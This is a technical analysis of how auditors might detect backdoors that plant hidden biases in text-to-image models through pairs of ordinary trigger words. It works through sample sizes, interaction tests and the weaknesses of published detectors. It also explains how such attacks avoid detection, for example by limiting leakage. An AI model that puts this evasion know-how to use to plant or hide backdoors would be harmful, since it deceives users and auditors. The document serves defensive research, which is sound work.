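| Old Chinese person | 62 | 312 | 332 |

An auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of bias to expect, so the safe number is closer to 312 per pair than to 48. A third trigger word would multiply the number of candidates by another thousand.

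The auditor could use fewer pictures by first testing every pair with 12 pictures per model, then retesting the 50,000 or so suspicious pairs with 45 new pictures each. For a bias as strong as the doctor bias, this takes about 14 million pictures per model instead of 48 million and keeps the overall power at about 80%. Testing only some of the pairs reduces the number far more. Combining 100 occupations with 50 activities makes 5,000 pairs, which need 33 pictures each, or 165,000 per model. One machine could make those in two days. This search could find the doctor bias and both president biases if its lists included their trigger words, but it wouldn't find "professor" with "cinematic".

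All these numbers depend on favourable assumptions: the auditor has a reference model, the labels are free of errors, and each picture comes from a different prompt containing the pair. (The bias rate varies between prompts, so nine pictures from one prompt are less informative than one picture from each of nine prompts.) The numbers also depend on the auditor already knowing which feature to count. Checking 50 features instead of one tightens the threshold again, but only raises n from 48 to 59. Labelling is the larger burden, because a vision-language model would have to answer 50 questions about each of 59 million pictures, or about 3 billion questions per model audited.

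### Why a bias can pass even when the prompt is right

TIBET generates 48 pictures per prompt and MineTheGap generates 15, both more than the exact test needs to detect the doctor bias. An audit of either size would probably reveal the difference if it included the prompt "a doctor reading" and the auditor had a reference model and counted skin colour. Usually, at least one of these conditions is not met.

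Many audits generate only one or a few pictures per prompt, and one picture is weak evidence. The altered model is 4.4 times as likely as the original to produce a dark-skinned doctor. If an auditor initially puts the chance that the model has this backdoor at 1 in 1,000, one such picture raises it to about 1 in 225. Five in a row would raise it to about 63%, but only for someone who had this exact feature in mind beforehand and knew how often the original model produces it, which is almost never true of users.

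Alignment scores don't measure features the prompt didn't request, so an auditor can't use them to distinguish a poisoned model from a repaired one. Cai and colleagues measured an average CLIP similarity of 0.3228 for their poisoned models and 0.3220 after they removed most of the bias.

Some bias scores measure how uneven the pictures are but ignore the direction. Suppose TIBET compared pictures of doctors reading with two variants, one dark-skinned and one light-skinned, and the similarity scores followed the shares of each. The original model's shares are 18.2% dark-skinned and 81.8% light-skinned, which gives a bias score of 0.64. The altered model's are 80.8% and 19.2%, which gives 0.62. The attack has reversed the model's default, but the bias score has fallen only slightly. The auditor could still see the reversal in the individual similarity scores or in TIBET's lists of common concepts.

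MineTheGap's score could also fail because it uses only the best-matching picture for each variation. At a bias rate of 80.8%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 15 pictures lacks the planted feature, and that one picture may be enough to match the variations that describe a lighter-skinned doctor. It is unclear how much this matters. The score did track gender imbalances across occupations, so it can detect partial skews, but it seems best suited to defaults that appear nearly every time, which an attacker has good reason to avoid.

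#### When there is no reference model

Without a reference model, a planted bias can look natural, as the one towards old Chinese people would. Training data statistics are a poor substitute. In LAION-400M, Naseh and colleagues found an old person in 58 of the 1,873 pictures whose captions contain "Chinese" and "eating", or 3.1%, while the unaltered Stable Diffusion XL generated one in 43.9% of cases. For dark-skinned doctors who are reading, the dataset's share is also far below the unaltered model's. Some of the web pictures may show no person at all, and the models didn't train on exactly this dataset. But the gaps are large enough that an auditor who used the dataset shares as the expected rates would wrongly report planted biases in unaltered models.

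Stable Bias and MineTheGap checked their rankings against real-world statistics. Such statistics can show that a model draws too few female plumbers, but there are no official figures on how often Einstein wore a top hat while writing, or on the colour of the wall behind a president.

Comparing one model's outputs across different prompts is more promising. In the altered Stable Diffusion 2, the rate of dark-skinned people was 47 points higher with both words than with "doctor" alone, compared with less than 2 points in the original. A jump of 47 points would be worth investigating even without a reference model. For "Chinese" and "eating", the jump was 26 points in the altered model and 12 in the original, so the altered model's result would be much harder to interpret on its own.

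#### When the feature is on nobody's list

An audit that checks gender and skin tone will miss a yellow wall, however many pictures it includes. Open-set detectors should do better, but they only check the attributes their language model lists. Cohen and colleagues give an ordinary example with the prompt "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it". OpenBias generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity that couldn't be answered because the pictures didn't show the person. MineTheGap's variations mentioned the location and whether the person was a child. MineTheGap can still miss a feature if none of its 15 variations mention it or if CLIP isn't sensitive to it.

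This probably explains much of OpenBias's trouble with B². According to Cai and colleagues, Naseh and colleagues tested OpenBias in the published version of their paper and found that it "struggle[s] to reliably detect the injected bias". Cai and colleagues don't say how often it failed, or whether the test prompts contained both trigger words, which would make a large difference. The 2024 preprint doesn't include the test. In their published abstract, Naseh and colleagues say more generally that biased pictures are hard to detect without knowing the bias in advance.

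Cai and colleagues attribute the failure to OpenBias's assumption that biases follow natural patterns. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because OpenBias counts answers to questions about the images, and the number of top hats it counts doesn't depend on what caused them. It matters more whether its questions cover hats at all.

A test by Cai and colleagues fits that reading. They gave OpenBias and their own tool, AutoDebias, 30 pictures per category from models with planted biases. OpenBias was right 46.6% of the time on general biases such as gender, race and age, and 15.6% of the time on headwear. It has no score for hairstyles, facial features or accessories, because its design didn't cover details such as spiky hair or sleeve tattoos. They compare its average of 31.1% with 91.6% for AutoDebias, but OpenBias's average covers only two of the five categories in AutoDebias's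 average. On those two, AutoDebias scored 98.7% and 96.2%, so the average gap there is wider.

However, the test was much easier than a real audit. The prompts were already suspected of containing triggers, and people had picked out pictures that clearly showed the planted feature and no others. The test shows that a vision-language model can name an unexpected feature when given the right pictures, but not that either tool could find the trigger words. The 46.6% is also surprisingly low for features that OpenBias was designed to detect, in models with bias rates of 85% or more, so part of the gap may come from how Cai and colleagues set it up.

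### When leakage betrays the attack

A standard audit can catch a composite trigger that leaks, meaning that one of its words alone shifts the outputs. About 100 pictures per model are enough to detect the leak from "doctor" alone (16.6% to 33.9%), and 56 are enough for the larger leak from "reading". A template audit using "a photo of a doctor" could therefore have caught this attack without the trigger pair, as long as it included a reference model.

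Searching for leakage also takes far fewer pictures than searching for pairs. If an auditor tests 2,000 single words and corrects the threshold for that many tests, detecting a leak as strong as that of "doctor" takes about 320 pictures per word, or 640,000 per model. If "doctor" stood out, the auditor could pair it with 1,000 other words at 29 pictures each, adding 29,000. The total of 669,000 is about one seventieth of the 48 million needed to test every pair directly. In practice the audit would need more pictures, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model draws many words. A difference on one word is therefore not yet evidence of tampering, and the auditor would have to test the pairs for each word that differed.

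Without a reference model, leakage can make the altered model look fairer in an audit. For "professor" alone, the leak brought the share of women much closer to half, so an auditor whose baseline was an equal split would judge the altered model fairer than the original. The share of dark-skinned doctors also moved closer to half. Auditors tend to look for rates that are too low for women or minorities, so a model with a planted bias that raises those rates may score well.

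An attacker can also reduce leakage by adding clean samples that contain only one of the trigger words, and some pairs leak very little even without them. If the one-point rise in yellow walls for "president" alone is real, confirming it would take about 25,000 pictures per model, a thousand times as many as a test of "president" and "writing" together would need.

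## Searching for unknown triggers through prompts and images

An auditor who can only send prompts and look at the pictures can find a composite trigger only by writing prompts that contain it. Few auditors can try every word pair, so the hardest part is choosing which pairs to try. The auditor then generates pictures from the suspect model and a reference model, has a vision-language model list the features that differ, and tests the suspicious pairs on new pictures. The four published tools discussed below can help with parts of this search, but only AutoDebias has a reported test on composite-trigger biases, and that test did not cover choosing which words to try.

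### Choosing the word pairs

One way to choose pairs is to combine the activities, adjectives, style words and nouns for people that the model's users type most often. It's important to count the words separately. "Doctor" and "reading" are both common in the Midjourney prompts but hardly ever occur together, so a list of the most common pairs would leave them out.

An auditor can also choose candidate triggers by considering why someone would plant a bias. Naseh and colleagues describe several motives. An advertiser might want a Nike T-shirt to appear when a prompt contains "boy" and "eating". Someone else might want to favour a politician, spread a false picture of a nationality or strengthen a racial stereotype. A bias can also change the mood, for example by making the person sad when a prompt contains "student" and "reading". For each motive, the auditor can list the people and situations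 it would involve, given who actually uses the model. For a tool that illustrates news stories, the list might combine political roles with "speaking", "voting" and "writing".

An attacker's likely motives can help an auditor choose which words to test, but they are less useful for predicting the visual feature those words trigger. An auditor interested in political images would probably have tried "president" with "writing", but would have had no reason to expect a yellow wall. The auditor should therefore not decide in advance which feature to look for.

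Testing single words first takes little compute and will expose a trigger that produces some of its bias when only one of its words is present. But the auditor still needs to test pairs of words that each produce normal-looking images alone.

Auditors can start with short, plain prompts, because the planted effect seems to be stronger in them. With the single prompt "Einstein writing a letter", the altered model drew a top hat in 74.3% of pictures, compared with 47.4% across the varied prompts. For the bald president with a red tie, the rates were 88.6% and 64.6%. Naseh and colleagues give no rates for the original model on these single prompts, so some of the difference may have existed before the model was altered. The auditor should still write several short prompts for each pair, because any single prompt can have quirks.

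### Listing and counting the features

The auditor runs the same prompts through the suspect model and a reference model. If the supplier says the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one, the public model is the obvious reference. For an online service, an earlier version might work, though any legitimate update since then will also show up as a difference.

The next step is to show a vision-language model a batch of pictures from each image model and ask an open question, such as which unrequested features are more common in one batch. In the AutoDebias test by Cai and colleagues, the detector correctly identified the planted feature 68.1% of the time when it received three pictures at once, 78.6% with five and 91.6% with ten. Ten pictures from each image model is therefore a reasonable minimum.

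In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced false alarms by asking a vision-language model to list the objects in a picture five times and keeping only those that appeared in at least three lists. The reduction was about five percentage points on attacks that swap one object for another.

Each feature on the list then becomes a yes/no question, which the vision-language model answers for a new set of pictures. Features were listed because they were unusually common in the first set, so testing them on that set again would make a feature that was common by chance look significant.

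The wording of the questions affects the measured bias rate. Naseh and colleagues asked LLaVA questions like "Is the person female?" and "Does the person look old?", which assume that the picture shows a person. If it shows an empty street, a "no" lowers the bias rate even though the picture is not evidence of how the text-to-image model draws people. An auditor can avoid this by first asking whether a person is visible and counting only the pictures that show one. Features that might occur separately, such as baldness and a red tie, also need separate questions.

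The auditor can now compare the two models' rates for each pair, using a threshold adjusted for the number of pairs and features tested. A large difference that persists in new pictures shows that the models treat the pair differently, but it doesn't yet show that the pair is the trigger.

### The interaction test

To find out whether a bias depends on the combination, the auditor needs four bias rates from each model:

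interaction = rate(both words) − rate(first only) − rate(second only) + rate(neither).

If each word adds a fixed number of percentage points whether or not the other is present, the result is zero. A positive result means the two words together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For "doctor" and "reading", the altered model gives 80.8 − 33.9 − 31.1 + 7.7 = 23.5 points, while the original gives 18.2 − 16.6 − 9.8 + 7.3 = −0.9. The table applies the test to all six B² biases, using the rates that Naseh and colleagues measured (rounding can shift the results by 0.1).

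| Words and planted feature | Altered model | Original model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "president" + "writing": bald, with a red tie | 45.0 | 3.2 | 41.8 |
| "Einstein" + "writing": top hat | 32.1 | −2.8 | 34.9 |
| "president" + "writing": yellow wall | 13.7 | −19.5 | 33.2 |
| "doctor" + "reading": dark-skinned doctor | 23.5 | −0.9 | 24.4 |
| "Chinese" + "eating": old person | 10.5 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
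| "professor" + "cinematic": female professor | −22.1 | −15.5 | −6.6 |

In the worst case, where all 20 pictures for a prompt give the same result, the differences in the last column have standard errors of four to seven points. The top four differences are far larger, but the one for old Chinese people could be due to chance.

The test misses the professor bias entirely. The interaction is negative in both models, and slightly more negative in the altered one, because "professor" alone already produces most of the effect. Comparing the two models on that word would reveal the change. A low interaction therefore doesn't show that a model is unaltered, only that the pair isn't the best description of what triggers the change.

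The yellow wall shows why the reference model matters here too. The attack moved the interaction by 33 points, from −19.5 in the original model to a modest-looking 13.7 in the altered one. An auditor who assumed that an unaltered model always gives zero would underestimate this change, and with another pair could wrongly suspect an unaltered model.

Part of the −19.5 probably comes from the choice of prompts. The "neither" prompts seem to come from PartiPrompts, a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts on many subjects. Many of those pictures may contain no person, desk or indoor wall, so we can't use their low rates to predict what would happen if someone changed only the two trigger words in a prompt about a president writing. The single-word prompts came partly from real users, while GPT-4 wrote all the prompts with both words, so the four groups differ in more than the trigger words. Running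 identical prompts on both models removes much of this problem from the last column, but not from the other two.

Matched prompts would be better. An auditor could use "a doctor reading on a bench", "a doctor sitting on a bench", "a teacher reading on a bench" and "a teacher sitting on a bench", then repeat the set with other places. The model also has defaults for "teacher" and "sitting", so the replacement words should vary too.

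The result also depends on adding percentages. If each word instead multiplied the odds of the feature, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor, the other three rates in the altered model would imply 73.5% dark-skinned doctors for prompts with both words, not far below the actual 80.8%. For Einstein's top hat, they would imply 18.3%, far below the actual 47.4%. The Einstein bias therefore looks composite on either scale, while the doctor bias looks composite mainly on the additive one. The unmatched "neither" prompts affect this calculation too. The choice of scale matters much less for deciding whether the model has changed than for describing the trigger, since a rise from 18.2% to 80.8% is large on any scale.

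The interaction test also needs many pictures. Detecting the 24.4-point difference for the doctor bias with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 150 pictures in each of eight groups, or roughly 1,200 in total. Comparing the models directly on the known pair takes about a dozen pictures from each. It therefore makes sense to screen with the direct comparison first and run the interaction test only on the few pairs that remain.

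### Software that writes the prompts

The screen only covers pairs that the auditor thought of. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, describe a method that writes its own prompts, called Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS). It looks for readable prompts that don't mention a chosen attribute, such as being male, but still produce it as often as possible. The score of a prompt s is

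log P(s) + λ log[(1/K) Σᵢ pᵢ(a)].

P(s) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt when instructed to keep it neutral, so the first term favours natural sentences. The second term averages over K pictures generated from different noise, and pᵢ(a) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that picture i shows attribute a. The number λ sets how much the pictures count compared with the wording. The method builds the prompt one token at a time, scoring several possible continuations at each step and keeping the best few.

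On Stable Diffusion 1.5, neutral prompts from the language model alone produced men in 69% of pictures. BGPS raised this to 76% at a low value of λ and 91% at a high one. When the target was women, their share rose from 27% to 43% and 66%. Plitsis and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, telling the language model to write subtly biased prompts without any feedback from the pictures. This produced 85% men or 46% women, depending on the target. BGPS beat those results only at the high setting, where about one prompt in six revealed the person's sex and had to be discarded.

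BGPS also found skews in models that other researchers had already debiased. On one of them, the language model's neutral prompts produced 59% men, while BGPS's prompts produced 76%. A model can therefore look balanced on a fixed list of prompts and still be skewed on others. This is also a concern when testing a repair.

Plitsis and colleagues tested only natural bias, but some of their results are relevant to composite triggers. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%, although no one had planted this effect. A 30-point jump when a second phrase is added to the first is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the jump is absent in the reference model.

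An auditor would need to adapt BGPS to search for planted triggers. Its classifiers use the denoiser's internal activations, which aren't available to someone who sees only the pictures. Classifiers that work on finished pictures could replace them, but would probably need more compute. The auditor also has to name the attribute in advance, which is easy for sex or skin colour but not for a yellow wall. On a single model, the search will tend to find the strongest natural stereotypes, whether or not a planted bias exists.

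A reference model could solve this last problem. The search could reward prompts that produce the attribute more often in the suspect model than in the reference, instead of prompts that simply produce it often. Plitsis and colleagues didn't test this version, but it would need only a small change to the second term.

A trigger with no leakage would still be hard to find, because a prompt with only one of its words would score no better than any other. Fixing the first word makes the search much easier. Plitsis and colleagues did this for six occupations by starting every prompt with "A photo of a person working as a", followed by the occupation. For engineers, BGPS raised the share of women from 21% to 68%. With "doctor" as the fixed word, "reading" could be one step away, and the jump in dark-skinned doctors would make it stand out. The language model would have to propose "reading" as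 a continuation, but it is likely to propose ordinary activities. An auditor could therefore supply the nouns and use the software to search for the second word.

### Software that names the planted feature

AutoDebias starts at a later stage. Its detector gives Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, a prompt and several pictures from one model. It instructs Gemini to list unrequested features that appear consistently, with up to two alternatives for each. If Gemini finds a bald head, for example, the alternatives might be other hairstyles. The tool's repair stage then uses the alternatives as targets.

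Cai and colleagues say that the tool needs no prior knowledge of the attack. This is true of the biased feature but not of the trigger words. Every example prompt in their supplement contains both words, so the tool only had to confirm a bias, not discover a trigger. Gemini was also told that the pictures "must contain biases", and the test doesn't measure how often the tool would raise a false alarm on an unaltered model.

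The benchmark tests repairs on 17 backdoor scenarios but detection on only five of them, one from each category. The supplement lists 18 combinations, but one, a lawyer with a mohawk, is missing from the results. The 91.6% detection accuracy is the average of the following scores, all with ten pictures.

| Words | Planted feature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading" | Dark skin | 98.7 |
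| "barista" + "black" | Sleeve tattoo | 97.1 |
| "surgeon" + "female" | Cowboy hat | 96.2 |
| "president" + "writing" | Bald head | 93.3 |
| "dentist" + "working" | Moustache | 73.0 |

The scoring also favored the detector, because Cai and colleagues ran it on successive groups of the hand-picked pictures and kept the strongest result. In a real audit, choosing the strongest result from an unaltered model's pictures in this way would make chance patterns look stronger.

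To remove false alarms, AutoDebias applies a severity threshold. A feature counts as a bias only if it appears in at least three pictures and

share of pictures with the feature − expected share > τ.

The main paper sets τ at 0.6, but the supplement gives 0.3 as the default. The supplement reports an F1 score, which combines the share of real biases found with the share of alarms that are correct, of 88.7% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 0.6. The main paper also reports 88.7%, so the experiments probably used 0.3. Cai and colleagues seem to have chosen that value using the same five scenarios on which they report detection, so the score may be somewhat optimistic.

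The B² results for varied prompts provide a separate check. If the expected share is the original model's rate, only the doctor bias passes a threshold of 0.6, rising by 62.6 points. The professor bias just misses it at 59.9, and the other four rise by 25 to 53 points. With a threshold of 0.3, all six pass except the bias towards old Chinese people, which rises by 24.9 points.

Ten pictures are too few to apply either threshold precisely. The yellow wall appears in 50.2% of the altered model's pictures and 13.5% of the original's, so it should pass the 0.3 threshold. But to pass, it would need to appear in at least five of the ten pictures, which happens only about 63% of the time.

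Cai and colleagues also give no procedure for estimating the expected share. If an auditor set it to zero, the unaltered Stable Diffusion XL would fail the test at a threshold of 0.3, because 43.9% of its pictures for "Chinese" and "eating" show an old person. With a reference model, the auditor can measure the expected share. A significance test on enough pictures then works better than a fixed threshold, because it can detect a reliable rise of 25 points and rule out a rise of 40 that could be due to chance.

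AutoDebias is therefore most useful for the listing step, because it can describe unexpected details. The auditor should remove the claim that the pictures must contain biases, include batches from the reference model, and record how often the tool reports a planted feature in those batches.

### Software that flags suspicious prompts

Input-level detectors check prompts one at a time. A service might use one as a filter, but an auditor could also run it on a large collection of users' prompts and search the flagged ones for possible triggers.

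*UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, detects prompts that contain triggers by measuring how similar their outputs are. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the end of the prompt, generates a picture from each version, and converts the pictures into vectors with an image encoder such as CLIP's. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures and combines the results into one score. The pictures should vary with the added phrase if the prompt is ordinary, but stay alike if it contains a trigger that forces a particular target. The method therefore marks a prompt as suspicious if its score is above a threshold, which the defender sets using some ordinary prompts.

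On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method's average AUC was 0.89 on each of two datasets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.96, for an attack that produces a fixed picture, and the worst was 0.81. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker when the attacker's pictures are as varied as normal ones. None of their tests used a composite trigger that shifts a feature the user didn't request.

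The B² rates suggest that UFID would do badly on such an attack. If a feature appears in a share p of pictures, two random pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². For dark-skinned doctors, this is 70% in the original model and 69% in the altered one, because the attack mostly reverses which skin colour is common. For Einstein's top hat, agreement falls from 87% to 50%, because nearly all the original pictures lack a hat and about half of the altered ones have one. The attack makes the pictures less alike on the planted feature, which UFID would treat as a sign of a clean prompt. Other features also affect the score, but there's no clear reason they would become more uniform.

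Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested UFID on other attacks. For an attack that produces a fixed picture, the average similarity rose from 0.82 on ordinary prompts to 0.94 on triggered ones, but for the black-and-white version of BadT2I it rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. Across eight attack settings, UFID had an average F1 score of 72.3% and wrongly flagged 48.8% of benign samples.

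BlackMirror, Li and colleagues' own method, compares the picture with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. The method treats objects that appear in only one list as suspicious. If the prompt asks for a dog but the picture shows a cat, for instance, both the missing dog and the unrequested cat are suspicious.

Most such mismatches are harmless, because every picture contains things the prompt didn't mention. BlackMirror therefore checks whether they are stable. It removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five pictures from the shortened versions, and asks the vision-language model whether each suspicious object is still there. If the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" on picture i are yᵢ and nᵢ, the stability of an unrequested object is

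(1/N) Σᵢ exp(yᵢ) / [exp(yᵢ) + exp(nᵢ)].

For a missing object, the method uses the probability of "no" instead. It flags the prompt if the highest stability score exceeds 0.999. Two similar checks test for pasted patches and unrequested styles.

BlackMirror achieved an average F1 score of 89.5% over the eight settings. It detected 95.4% of the triggered samples and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the benign ones, compared with 93.1% without the stability check. On a second set of targets, its F1 score was 88.5% and it wrongly flagged 11.0% of benign samples. Using a vision-language model doesn't fully explain these results, since a simpler baseline built on one scored 69.3%. The method took about 25 seconds per prompt, 6% more than UFID.

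One of these attacks, EvilEdit, uses pairs of ordinary words, such as "cute dog", as triggers, and BlackMirror scored 85.7% on it. But EvilEdit replaces the object the user requested. Li and colleagues didn't test any attack that leaves the requested content intact and skews something else, and three parts of their design would cause problems with such an attack.

The first problem is that shortening a prompt can remove part of the trigger. Li and colleagues assume that a correctly drawn object has nothing to do with the trigger, so their method deletes the object's name from the prompt. This works for "cute dog" because the dog is missing from the picture, so its name stays in the prompt. In B², "doctor" is half of the trigger, but the doctor is drawn correctly. If the method deletes the word, the bias weakens, and BlackMirror would classify it as harmless.

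BlackMirror's object list is also too narrow. It could include a top hat or a red tie, but it doesn't separately list skin colour, age or sex, which are properties of a person. An auditor could add these to the questions.

The most serious problem is that the method requires near-perfect stability. Even if it listed skin colour and never deleted a trigger word, all five pictures would show the feature only 34% of the time at a bias rate of 80.8%, and about 2% of the time at the 47.4% rate for Einstein's top hat. A looser threshold of 0.5 would catch more of these cases, but it raised the share of false alarms to between 28% and 50% on the four object-swapping attacks.

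Stability also doesn't separate planted bias from natural bias in the way Li and colleagues suggest. They argue that mismatches caused by a model's natural bias tend to disappear when the prompt changes. That may be true of a stray tree in the background, but stereotypes can be very stable. AlDahoul and colleagues found that about 95% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men. At that rate, all five pictures would show a man about 78% of the time, more than twice as often as they would all show the planted skin colour. So the stability check would flag this natural bias more readily than the backdoor.

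The published scores may also not hold for biases that appear only some of the time. Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as benign when it produced a normal picture, which is reasonable for an attack that nearly always works. But at a bias rate of 50%, half of the triggered prompts would count as benign, and a detector could score well without recognising them.

Even a detector that worked this well on composite triggers would produce mostly false alarms on real prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the false-alarm rate is 15.1%, the detector would flag about 1,500 harmless prompts for every one that contains the trigger. Running the same prompts through the reference model could narrow these down, since a natural bias should cause similar numbers of alarms on both models. Words that occur mainly in prompts flagged only on the suspect model would be good candidates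 for the next round of pairs.

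## Detectors that look inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine the calculations that produce a picture as well as the picture itself. This might help with composite triggers, because a planted default could disturb those calculations even when each picture looks unremarkable. Five detectors published between 2024 and September 2026 illustrate the main approaches. Like UFID and BlackMirror, they check one prompt at a time, so the auditor still has to run a prompt that contains the trigger.

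None of the five papers tested B² or any other attack in which two ordinary words together skew a feature the prompt left open. The closest cases are phrases such as "beautiful cat", which make the model replace the cat with something else. The comments below on how each detector would handle a composite-trigger bias are therefore inferences from how it works.

### Attention maps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2IShield* (2024), published the first detector of this kind. It uses the words' attention maps, which normally differ because words like "man" and "beach" belong in different places. In the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied, the trigger forces the model to draw one particular thing whatever else the prompt contains, and the other words' maps come to resemble the trigger's. Their simpler test measures how far the maps lie from their average:

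F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖,

where Mᵢ is the map of word i, M̄ is the mean of all L maps, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. If F is below 2.5, the maps are suspiciously alike and the tool flags the prompt. A second test uses the covariance between maps and a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so it needs examples of backdoors.

Wang and colleagues tested Struppek and colleagues' look-alike character attack, which later papers call Rickrolling, and VillanDiffusion, which alters the denoiser. The average F1 score was 86.5% for the first test and 88.9% for the second.

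These results depend on the trigger taking over the whole prompt. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that T2IShield's F1 score fell to 20.4% and 36.0% on two attacks that replace a single object. When "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, the words for the rest of the scene keep their normal attention maps. B² should disturb the maps even less, because the image still contains the doctor and the book, so every word has its usual region to attend to. The planted skin colour changes how the face looks, but the maps only record where each word has influence.

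T2IShield's method for locating the trigger has another problem with word pairs. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates an image from each half, keeps the half whose image resembles the original, and repeats this until one word remains. If "doctor" falls in one half and "reading" in the other, neither half contains the full trigger. When neither image is similar enough to the original, the tool classifies the detection as a false alarm.

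Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, also use cross-attention, but they disturb it on purpose. Their tool, SET, multiplies the relevance scores S by a factor λ before the network turns them into weights, which gives the output

R(λ) = softmax(λS)V.

A λ above 1 concentrates attention on the best-matching words, and a λ below 1 spreads it out. SET measures how much the output changes at five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. A small network learns the usual pattern of changes from 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags prompts whose changes don't fit that pattern.

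A case with two words shows why a backdoor might matter here. If the words have relevance scores a and b, attention weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, then

dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂).

The response depends on how unevenly the words compete and how much their contributions differ, and a backdoor could change either. Li, Li and colleagues also prove that clean and triggered prompts respond differently near λ = 1, but the proof assumes that the two groups have different sensitivities, which is most of the conclusion. SET also uses values of λ far from 1, which the proof does not cover.

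SET's average AUC over five attacks was 0.951 with 1,000 clean prompts. This result looks fragile, because the AUC was 0.618 with 800 prompts, 0.445 with 1,200 and 0.701 with 1,500. Li, Li and colleagues explain that extra clean prompts can widen the range the tool accepts as normal. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the AUC rises again at 1,500. An auditor has no known backdoors to tune the tool against, so its AUC in practice could be much closer to chance than to 0.951.

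Even a stable version might not detect B². The range of normal responses has to include responses to prompts that explicitly ask for a dark-skinned doctor. If the backdoor adds similar information to the model's computation, the response to a prompt about a doctor reading could fall within that range.

### The effect of each word

Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), look for single words with too much influence. Their tool, NaviT2I, replaces each content word in turn with a blank token and runs only the first denoising step. It then measures how much the activations (the outputs of the network's layers) change, compared with how much the meaning changes:

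Vₖ = change in activations when word k is blank / change in the text embedding.

A trigger should have a high V, because removing it affects the model more than its meaning would explain. The tool divides the highest V in the prompt by the average of the rest, leaving out the top quarter of values, and flags the prompt if this ratio is unusually high.

Zhai, Li and colleagues use the first step because the prompt has most of its influence early in the run. When they switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through, the final picture followed the earlier prompt, even when the later one covered more of the steps. Using one step also makes the tool fast, at about 1.2 seconds per prompt compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

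The average AUC over eight settings was 0.963. For the object-replacement attacks, however, the researchers kept only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked. A composite-trigger bias often doesn't show in the output, so this selection makes the test easier than an audit would be.

The default threshold also produces many false alarms. It is 1.2 standard deviations above the average score for clean prompts, so about 11.5% of clean prompts exceed it if their scores are normally distributed, as the method assumes. If the trigger is rare, almost every alarm would be false, as with BlackMirror, so an auditor would do better to rank the prompts by score and examine the highest.

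Zhai, Li and colleagues argue that a trigger of several words shouldn't defeat the tool, since removing any one of them usually switches the attack off. This partly applies to B², where removing "reading" more than halves the rate of dark-skinned doctors. However, the tool divides the change in activations by the change in meaning. An invisible character or the word "beautiful" adds little meaning, so a large effect on the activations stands out. Removing "doctor" changes the meaning a great deal and should change the activations a great deal in any model, so the extra change from a planted skin colour could easily be missed.

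Short prompts would make this worse. "A doctor reading a book" has three content words, so leaving out the top quarter removes only one. The other trigger word will usually stay in the average and lower the ratio. With six content words, leaving out the top quarter would remove both trigger words. NaviT2I may therefore work better on longer prompts, although the planted effect seems stronger in short ones.

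GrainPS, a tool from Xu and colleagues, scores words in pairs, which is closer to what a search for composite triggers needs. It pairs each word in the prompt with each noun that names an object, such as "beautiful" with "cat". It then computes the cross-attention keys and values for the pair and for the noun alone, and averages their cosine similarity over the layers. "Beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in a clean model, but not in one with the "beautiful cat" backdoor.

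Some harmless pairs also differ a lot, such as "motorcycle store" and "store". GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two texts:

score = similarity in the image model − similarity in BERT.

A strongly negative score means that the extra word changes how the image model processes the noun far more than expected from ordinary language. The tool flags a prompt if a word gets enough low scores, counting a low score twice when the word is next to the noun. Its F1 score averaged 91.3% over four attacks, compared with 54.4% for T2IShield and 47.4% for UFID.

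GrainPS would catch B² only if it detected that "doctor reading" had moved away from "doctor". The phrase may have moved slightly towards dark skin, but it still describes a doctor. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the average of the lowest 5% of scores from clean prompts. That works when a backdoor turns a cat into a zebra, but a shift in skin colour would probably be too small to cross the threshold.

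The pairing could still be worth adapting, because an auditor can score a pair without generating a picture. An auditor with a reference model could compute the keys and values for a million word pairs in both models, and look for pairs that changed more than their separate words did. Even at a third of a second per pair, one machine would need about four days per model, whereas a direct search would take 18 months to generate its pictures. None of the five papers tries this, and it would miss a bias stored elsewhere in the denoiser, so an auditor should first test it on a model with a known composite trigger.

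### The whole denoising run

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, model how clean runs proceed and treat any departure as suspicious. At each step, their tool, NDDL, records a compact summary of the attention weights, the unfinished image and the predicted noise. The summary covers properties such as how concentrated the attention is, how much the image has changed since the previous step, and how its content divides between coarse and fine detail. A small network trained on clean prompts predicts the next summary from the current one. The error at step t is

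Eₜ = (1/d) ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²,

where r is the actual summary, r̂ the predicted one and d the number of values in it. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the worst window, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in the average for the whole run.

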